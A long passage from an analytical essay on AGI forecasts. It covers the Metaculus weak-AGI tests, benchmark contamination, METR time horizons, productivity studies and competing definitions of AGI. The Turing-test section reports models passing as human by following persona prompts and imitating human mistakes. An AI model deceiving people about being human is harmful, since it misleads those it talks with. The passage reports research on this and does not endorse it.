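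### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on this idea, ran from 1991 to around 2019. No program ever won its silver prize, which was for passing as human in text-only conversation.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the best evidence on this condition. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was human. The participants, who were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and people recruited online, played 1,023 games in total.

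| System | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the interrogator chooses between two candidates. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, which means interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's explanation that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by showing how much they knew.

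The result depended heavily on the persona prompt, which told the model what sort of person to be and how that person would write. Without it, GPT-4.5 lost to the human almost two times in three. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own. The need for a prompt limits what the result shows about the model, but it is not a reason to reject the result, because the Metaculus question does not forbid helpful prompts.

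The dispute over the Loebner rules is mostly about the length of the conversation and the skill of the judges. In the contest's later years, judges had about 25 minutes to find a weakness, compared with five in the study. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, did not think its conditions were enough to say that AI had passed. UC San Diego describes a replication with 15-minute conversations in which models still passed as human. This answers much of the objection about time but not the one about judges, since neither experiment used people practised at catching chatbots. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus.

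Aguirre asked only for a test of the Loebner type, and GPT-4.5 probably met that requirement. The same case would be much harder to make for Metaculus's separate question on "general AI", which requires a two-hour adversarial test with images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

### The Winograd test and the SAT

A Winograd problem is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by understanding the situation. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The original set has fewer than 300 sentences, and in some of them a program can guess the answer from which words tend to appear together. WinoGrande, the larger test that Aguirre gave as an example of a robust version, removes many of these clues. People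 score about 94% on it.

GPT-3 did not meet this condition. OpenAI reported scores of 88% to 90% on the original sentences, just under the threshold, and 78% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 came closer on WinoGrande in March 2023, with 87.5%. Google's PaLM 2 scored 90.9% in May 2023, so a general language model had probably met the condition by then, about three years later than Mollick's list implies. Developers of newer models seldom report WinoGrande scores. The leading models of 2026 would very likely do at least as well as PaLM 2, but settling the Metaculus question would require running the test again.

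GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at the 89th percentile. This is well above the required 75th percentile, which was a score of about 600 in 2016. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, scored 590. But OpenAI gave GPT-4 images only for questions that included a picture, and the Metaculus condition requires the system to read whole pages. This difference no longer matters much, since current models can read charts in scientific papers and solve competition problems far harder than anything on the SAT.

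The limit on training data is a more serious obstacle. Developers train large models on text from across the web, where past SAT papers and practice books are easy to find, and they don't publish full lists of what they used. Every leading model has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject all of them, however well they score.

Aguirre presumably included the limit to prevent a system from passing by memory. A newly written exam would be a much better safeguard, but his wording specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, which have been online for years. If a model scored the same on an old exam and a new one of equal difficulty, memorised answers would not explain the result, and failing the model for what was in its training data would seem perverse. To pass it, though, the judges would still have to set aside the literal text.

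### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player guides a small explorer through an underground pyramid, climbing ladders, collecting keys and jumping over skulls. The first level has 24 rooms. One trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the game as a reason to bet against the milestone.

It became famous among AI researchers because ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its score, fails on it. To earn any points in the opening room, the player must climb down, cross gaps, avoid a skull and climb up to a key, and one badly timed jump is fatal. A program that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it has no points to learn from.

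In October 2018 OpenAI got around this by rewarding its system for reaching unfamiliar screens. A fixed network with random settings converted each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were poor for screens the system had rarely seen, so the system received a bonus in proportion to the error. The bonus drew it towards new rooms even when the score didn't change. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* reports that the best version found 22 rooms and occasionally all 24. Willison (2018) noted that it did so without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

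A month later, Uber's researchers announced Go-Explore, a different method. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) describes it as solving the game. Go-Explore records the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't lose promising routes. The best earlier system had averaged 11,347 points and had completed the first level at one point in only one of ten tries.

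Neither system came near the time limit. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames

OpenAI's standard training run used about 2 billion frames, or more than 9,000 hours, over 90 times the 100-hour limit. Go-Explore also far exceeded the limit. Both systems were specialised programs that could not have attempted an SAT question or described what they were doing.

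After 2018, researchers stopped treating the game as an urgent problem, and forecasters did not anticipate how little progress would follow. In early 2021, 35 of them predicted the record score for February 2023 among systems without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median was 1.08 million points, according to Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021). The actual record was 43,791, about what Go-Explore had already averaged by 2019. The median forecast was about 25 times too high, and even the lower quartile, 137,400, was well above the result.

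General systems could already explain an SAT answer but were poor at games that needed accurate movement. The blogger whybyfire tried video games on Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the Metaculus question. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The blogger considers the question resolved in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and DeepMind's Atari-playing Agent57 appeared, and blames the 100-hour game requirement for keeping it open.

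Models have improved greatly since Operator, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The games in that test wait for the player's next move, whereas Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time. But the limit applies to the equivalent of real-time play, so an experimenter could reasonably pause the game while a slow model decides what to do. Language models have also been trained on maps and walkthroughs of the game, which Aguirre's conditions allow because they limit prior exposure only for the SAT.

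A leading model of late 2026 may well be able to explore the 24 rooms within the limit. But no general system is widely known to have done so, and strong results on other games don't demonstrate that one can.

### How the forecast moved

The Metaculus community changed its mind about the date several times, by as much as 14 years.

| When people made the forecast | Median date | Roughly how far away |
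|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| October 2022 | About 2028 | 5 to 6 years |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | 2 years |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 1.7 years |
| Late 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | 2 years |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2 years |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 14 months |

The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. PaLM, Gato and other new models came out in 2022, during that period, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The median date then moved later almost as fast as time passed, so forecasters still put weak AGI about two years away in June 2026, as they had in March 2023.

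Some of this drift comes from correct updating rather than a failure to learn. Each month without the event eliminates the earliest dates in a forecast and pushes the median of the remaining dates later. In July 2026, for example, the Metaculus forecast had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a median of 3 September 2027 and an upper quartile of 1 November 2029. If 23 September 2026 passed without the event or any other news, the new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere between September 2027 and November 2029.

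If the monthly chance of success is constant and the median wait is two years, the probability of waiting at least t years is 2^(−t/2). That is about 32% for the three and a quarter years from March 2023 to June 2026, so the long wait alone is weak evidence against the 2023 forecast. It is stronger evidence given how much AI improved during those years, because the improvement should have raised the chance of success. Forecasters who expected the improvement would have had even more reason to think the question would resolve soon.

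In the summer of 2026, the forecast suddenly moved to an earlier date as leading models began to make progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It is unclear whether this progress caused the change, since AI was also advancing quickly in mathematics and other fields.

### Why four conditions take longer than one

A question with several required conditions resolves when the last of them is met. If four conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met is

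0.8⁴ = 0.41

Someone who is fairly confident that a system will pass each test should therefore still expect it to fail at least one of the four. To have a 50% chance of passing all four, it needs about an 84% chance on each, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

The same calculation gives the median date for the whole question. If the four waiting times have the same distribution, it is the date by which each condition has an 84% chance of being met. If each condition also has a constant chance per month and a median wait of three years, the median wait for all four is about eight years. A forecaster who expects each test to take about three years and gives the same answer for the whole question is wrong by about five years, even if the estimate for each test is right.

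Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents needed only two of seven milestones to win their bet, whereas the Metaculus question required all four of its milestones. If each milestone independently had a 50% chance of being met, the opponents would have a 94% chance of winning, and the Metaculus question would have a 6% chance of resolving. Someone with that view of AI progress should have expected Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet and the Metaculus question to stay open.

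The four tests are correlated, like the bet's milestones, and if they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of passing all four would stay at 80%. But the question also requires that one system do everything and that somebody demonstrate it or vouch for it. Counting these as two more independent conditions at 80% each lowers the chance of meeting all six to 26%.

The multiplication also matters less once some of the tests have been passed. If a judge accepts the Turing, Winograd and SAT results, the date depends almost entirely on when someone connects a strong model to an Atari emulator and publishes the run. No AI company has much commercial reason to do that. The 2022 tournament team doubted anyone would try, and it has been right so far.

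Developers have even less reason to work on the Turing test. They usually train their assistants to say that they are AI, and a model that convincingly claims to be human is bad publicity. So the Metaculus question can stay open long after AI systems have the required abilities.

### Too early on weak AGI, too late on test scores

The Metaculus community's MATH forecast for June 2025 was too low, but its 2023 forecasts for weak AGI were too early. Their median dates, in 2025 and January 2026, have passed without the question resolving. The community could make both errors because the questions had different requirements. Developers competed on MATH, and forecasters only had to predict the best score by any system. The weak-AGI question requires all four of its tests to be passed, and developers had abandoned the one on which progress was slowest.

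Some forecasters may also have answered a looser question than the one Aguirre wrote. From the title alone, they could have estimated when AI would seem roughly as capable as an educated person, without considering details such as how many hours of Atari the system may play. Those dates could be accurate for the looser question but too early for the formal criteria.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The Metaculus question still being open is poor evidence against that finding, because the delay could be due as much to nobody having had an AI play the required video game as to the pace of AI.

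The Metaculus crowd was not always too early, either. Its median of October 2042 will prove too late if the question resolves in the next 15 years, which now seems very likely unless the judges enforce the limit on SAT training data.

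## Does a human-level score show human-level ability?

A test score is useful mainly as evidence of skills the test doesn't measure. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually learned to examine patients, so the score is a fair sign of that skill even if the exam leaves it out. An AI system can get the same score without being able to examine patients. Critics argue that human-level scores therefore overstate what AI can do. Some of their evidence concerns errors and loopholes in the tests, but the more important evidence compares test scores with performance at work.

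### Errors and loopholes

Contamination is the best-known problem. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a random fraction c of the questions and would get a fraction s right without help. Its expected score is

c + (1 − c)s

so memorisation adds c(1 − s). A model that could answer 60% of the questions by itself and has memorised a quarter of them gains 10 points. A model that could answer 95% gains only about one. Contamination can make a mediocre model look good, but it adds little to the score of a model that is already near the top.

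Researchers can measure how much memorisation raises a score by writing new questions of the same difficulty. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024, the leading models scored almost as well on the new questions, but some others scored up to 8 percentage points lower, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones.

Wrong answer keys mostly lower a model's score, because they mark right answers as wrong. They also make small differences between scores meaningless. OpenAI's o1 beat the estimated specialist score on MMLU by 2.5 points, much less than the 6.49% of questions that Gema and colleagues estimated to be faulty.

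Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave several language models only the answer options from MMLU and two other tests. In 11 of 12 cases the models did better than they would have by always picking the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points. Some of this may be real reasoning, since a clever test-taker can sometimes work out the question from the options, but it isn't the knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

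A weak human baseline can make a legitimate score look impressive. For example, GPT-3 beat the crowd workers tested on MMLU, but they had scored only about ten percentage points above random guessing.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons avoid several of these problems, because they express a score as the length of a task and not as a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each in the current procedure. For every model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. It can be written as

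p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β).

The 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes.

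| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.81, and if the curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report such figures because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

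Repeated attempts don't always help a model complete a task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%. With five attempts at each task and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer, it would complete about 66% of all these tasks. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, five attempts would complete 97%. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from tasks a model can't do at all, rather than from occasional failures on tasks it can do.

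The gap also closes with time. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of about three hours. The leading model of August 2025 could complete tasks of that length about half the time. At least on tasks of this kind, going from 50% to 80% reliability took about nine months.

### How far to trust the horizons

The estimates for the newest models are rough. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had completed most of the tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long enough to show where its limit was. METR warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The apparent jump in the ratio for Opus 4.6 may be partly noise.

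The human times are uncertain too. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, so they probably take longer than an expert who works on it every day, which makes AI look better. Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because a task that half the people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler counted those failures and found that the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single model's horizon.

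A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons came from AI systems moving through this 2-to-30-minute range.

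*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. But neither the original nor the new tasks were a sample of the work in anyone's job.

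### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR designs its tasks so that a stranger can understand them and a computer can usually score them, but in most jobs people have to find out what is wanted, remember earlier conversations and deal with colleagues. METR's studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

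The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a failure of an older and much simpler kind of AI. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool that predicted which patients would develop sepsis. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

AI companies now publish some figures on how well their agents do the companies' own work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more detailed results two months later. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training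 runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly that length, compared with about a working week in METR's tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam found a similar gap at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used models' overall benchmark results to estimate the 80% time horizons they would have in METR's tests. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, he estimated 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

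The size of the gap is open to dispute. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations, and 26.7 hours is well above the range METR could measure at the time. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests researchers give to agents may be impossible. A new hire with no background on the project would fail at some of these requests too, so a fair comparison would give new hires the same ones. Even if these problems account for a factor of five in the gap, agents would still be far less reliable at work than in tests.

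The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. A few weeks later, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. Both tests use paid work, but GDPval's tasks are much smaller and come with clear instructions and the necessary files. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the models of December 2026, but it is a good check on scores from the end of 2025.

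### Does AI help people finish more work?

Benchmark scores can also be compared with how much people produce using AI. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* calls it the most credible test of AI coding tools up to that time. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, although they had expected it to save them time and afterwards still believed it had.

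A trial like this provides little evidence about whether AI could do the tasks alone. These programmers knew their projects so well that explaining a task to the AI and correcting its work could take longer than doing it themselves. AI would have had a better chance of saving them time on an unfamiliar project.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI, so METR probably missed some of the cases in which AI helped most.

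Newer models help people more than older ones on at least one kind of task where results are very easy to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compared the two models but didn't measure the total benefit of using one.

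The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looks at finished software. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. AI raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

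Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study did not estimate how unsupervised agents affect releases, because those agents can't release software. Without them, the rise in commits is 140%, which is still nearly five times the rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by bottlenecks. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. The study puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where 0 would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. To see what this implies, suppose that finished output depends equally on code and human effort, and that human effort stays fixed. If the amount of code grows by a factor x, output grows by a factor of

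((x^(−3) + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

With 140% more code (x = 2.4), output rises by 23%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. The equal shares are illustrative, but the example shows why even a perfect coding model could raise total output only a little until another part of the process speeds up.

These results are therefore stronger evidence against large economic effects than against high ability. An AI could write code as well as any person, and its code would still have to wait for review. However, the study also found a possible sign of poor quality. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps mostly rose, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had not found them. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

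### The "growing chasm"

A broader explanation for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance at real work is that AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

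The way models are trained gives a good reason to expect such a divide. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder when a result takes months to judge, as with choosing a research direction, or when experts disagree about what counts as good.

Benchmark designers also need tasks they can score cheaply and consistently, and those are the tasks developers can most easily train AI on. Even an uncontaminated benchmark with a perfect answer key will therefore tend to cover the work AI does best. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists several abilities that existing benchmarks hardly measure, including lifelong learning, social reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

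Kapoor and colleagues tested the idea by asking agents to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

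These results are good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to successive models, and most of these results come from a single round. Counting only papers worth accepting, or evaluations worth using, can also hide progress, because a model that has improved from hopeless to nearly good enough still scores zero. Naam compared two dates and found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied, but four months is a short period.

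The divide isn't absolute either. AI did well in 2025 on GDPval, which has no automatic answer key. Clear instructions may matter as much as automatic scoring.

Some people who expect very rapid progress agree that high benchmark scores would not mean AI could automate the corresponding work. In 2025, members of the AI 2027 team and the proponents of "AI as normal technology" said so in a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). They also agreed that existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028, which is happening ahead of schedule. Unless strong AGI came first, they expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029.

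### Which objections has 2026 weakened?

Memorisation no longer explains the best results. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no training set could have contained those proofs. When a computer checks a proof, there is also no faulty answer key or list of options to exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems for a model that had already helped to solve open problems, so the score very likely reflects real ability. Newer tests are also harder to game, including ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra almost completed in one of two setups.

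Sceptics who named particular things AI could not do have a poor record too. In January 2025, a Carnegie Endowment report (2025) observed that many such claims had quickly proved false and that it had become difficult to make a benchmark that lasted. The sceptics' record since then has been much worse.

Another reply is that scores on different tests correlate strongly. If each high score came from a loophole in one test, a model's score on chemistry questions wouldn't predict its scores on programming or puzzles. The correlation suggests that the tests share a common factor, which may be something like general ability. The correlation can't show that this ability extends to untested work, because nearly all the tests have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Scores that all rise over time will also correlate even if they have little else in common.

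Epoch AI has checked this directly. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number, and in late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks come from one small research organisation and don't represent the whole economy, but they are ordinary work for educated people.

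Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores that AI is useful. Customers spent more on AI than even the optimists had forecast, and they would be unlikely to spend that much on memorised answers. But people will also pay for a fast assistant whose work they have to check, so revenue doesn't show that AI matches a person at the whole job.

The strongest sign that test results carry over to real work comes from AI companies. METR spent part of the autumn examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, AI is already doing a lot of valuable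 work in a field with many open-ended problems.

This finding is less decisive than it sounds because it relies partly on Epoch's capabilities index, which is built from benchmark scores. That makes it partly circular as evidence of what benchmark scores are worth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on the index.

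The reliability objection is weaker than it was, because the 80% horizon keeps growing. It still applies to work that needs near-certainty, which nobody has measured well. The objection about untidy, open-ended work has held up best. METR (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, called it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 but limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks". It also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

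## How do definitions of AGI lead to different dates?

When Barnett conceded his bet in March 2023, a reader told him that he should also expect AGI sooner. The fire-alarm post had warned of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, while Barnett's median date for AGI was still 2047. In the comments on his and Besiroglu's original offer, Barnett replied that people often use "AGI" to mean something much weaker than he did. In two years, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

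Depending on the definition of AGI, Barnett could therefore give dates 22 years apart without changing his beliefs. Two years earlier the gap would have been 40 years, so the new models had also led him to expect less time between the two milestones. He still expected a long gap because regulation, war or other setbacks might delay the effects of very impressive software.

His date for a transformed world also depended on how he summarised it. His median was 2047, but he thought the single most likely year was about 2034, because the list of possible delays gave his distribution a long tail of late dates. Suppose the waiting time from 2023 follows a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for quantities with such a tail. With a most likely value of 11 years and a median of 24, the average is

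√(24³ / 11) ≈ 35 years

which gives 2058. Three people with exactly this forecast could report 2034, 2047 and 2058.

### Definitions based on mental ability

By the loosest definition, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already qualified because they could do tasks they hadn't been directly trained to do. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports Agüera y Arcas's view that generality is separate from skill, so the first large language models were general even though they weren't very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Chen and colleagues also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived.

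Marcus and two colleagues replied to such claims in *Nature*, objecting that high benchmark scores are not the same as real-world flexibility, which has historically been central to the idea of AGI. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on test scores, but it doesn't quite answer Agüera y Arcas, whose argument is about the range of tasks a model can attempt.

Other researchers care about how a system learns. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this standard, two systems with the same skills could be classified differently if one needed far more practice to learn them.

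*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition closest to weak AGI. It requires a system to match the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but it would be a poor forecast because progress was uneven across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, up from GPT-4's zero. But it did no better than GPT-4 on speed, accurate recall of stored knowledge, or storing new long-term memories. Both models scored zero on the last of these, and a system that still did so but was perfect at everything else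 would score 90%.

In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a series based on time. He would call a system a "one-minute AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given one minute per task. The same definition applies to longer periods, such as an hour, a day or a year. A one-hour AGI could diagnose patients or write a short article, and a one-month AGI could found a start-up. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

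His scale works best if a model's limit is similar in every field, but so far the limits have differed. METR's time horizons, for example, were far shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. A model could handle programming tasks well over an hour long and still be limited to tasks under a few minutes in another field.

The harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions asks when the first "general AI" system will arrive, and its conditions include the two-hour adversarial Turing test. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 8 November 2030, about three years later than for the four-test question on weak AGI. A smaller group of forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding those months to the weak-AGI median puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before "general AI". Medians don't add exactly, and different people answered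 the two questions, but some forecasters probably also interpreted the terms differently.

### Definitions based on work

A typical adult is a low standard for most jobs. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that employers hire people with the relevant skills, not people chosen at random. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compare AI with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that beats the median skilled person is "competent AGI", one that beats 90% of them is "expert AGI", and one that beats everyone is superintelligent. In a 2025 update they still rated AI as "emerging AGI", which is below competent. DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years".

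OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and does most economically valuable work better than people do. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The list of valuable work could also change as AI improves, because people may pay little for a task once AI does it for almost nothing.

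High-level machine intelligence is a stricter definition because it covers every task, not just most valuable work. In Grace's later survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for automating every occupation. These dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference shows how much a question's phrasing can matter even when the definitions are nearly equivalent.

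The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel a more exact definition in April and May 2026. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

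People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 25% = 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%.

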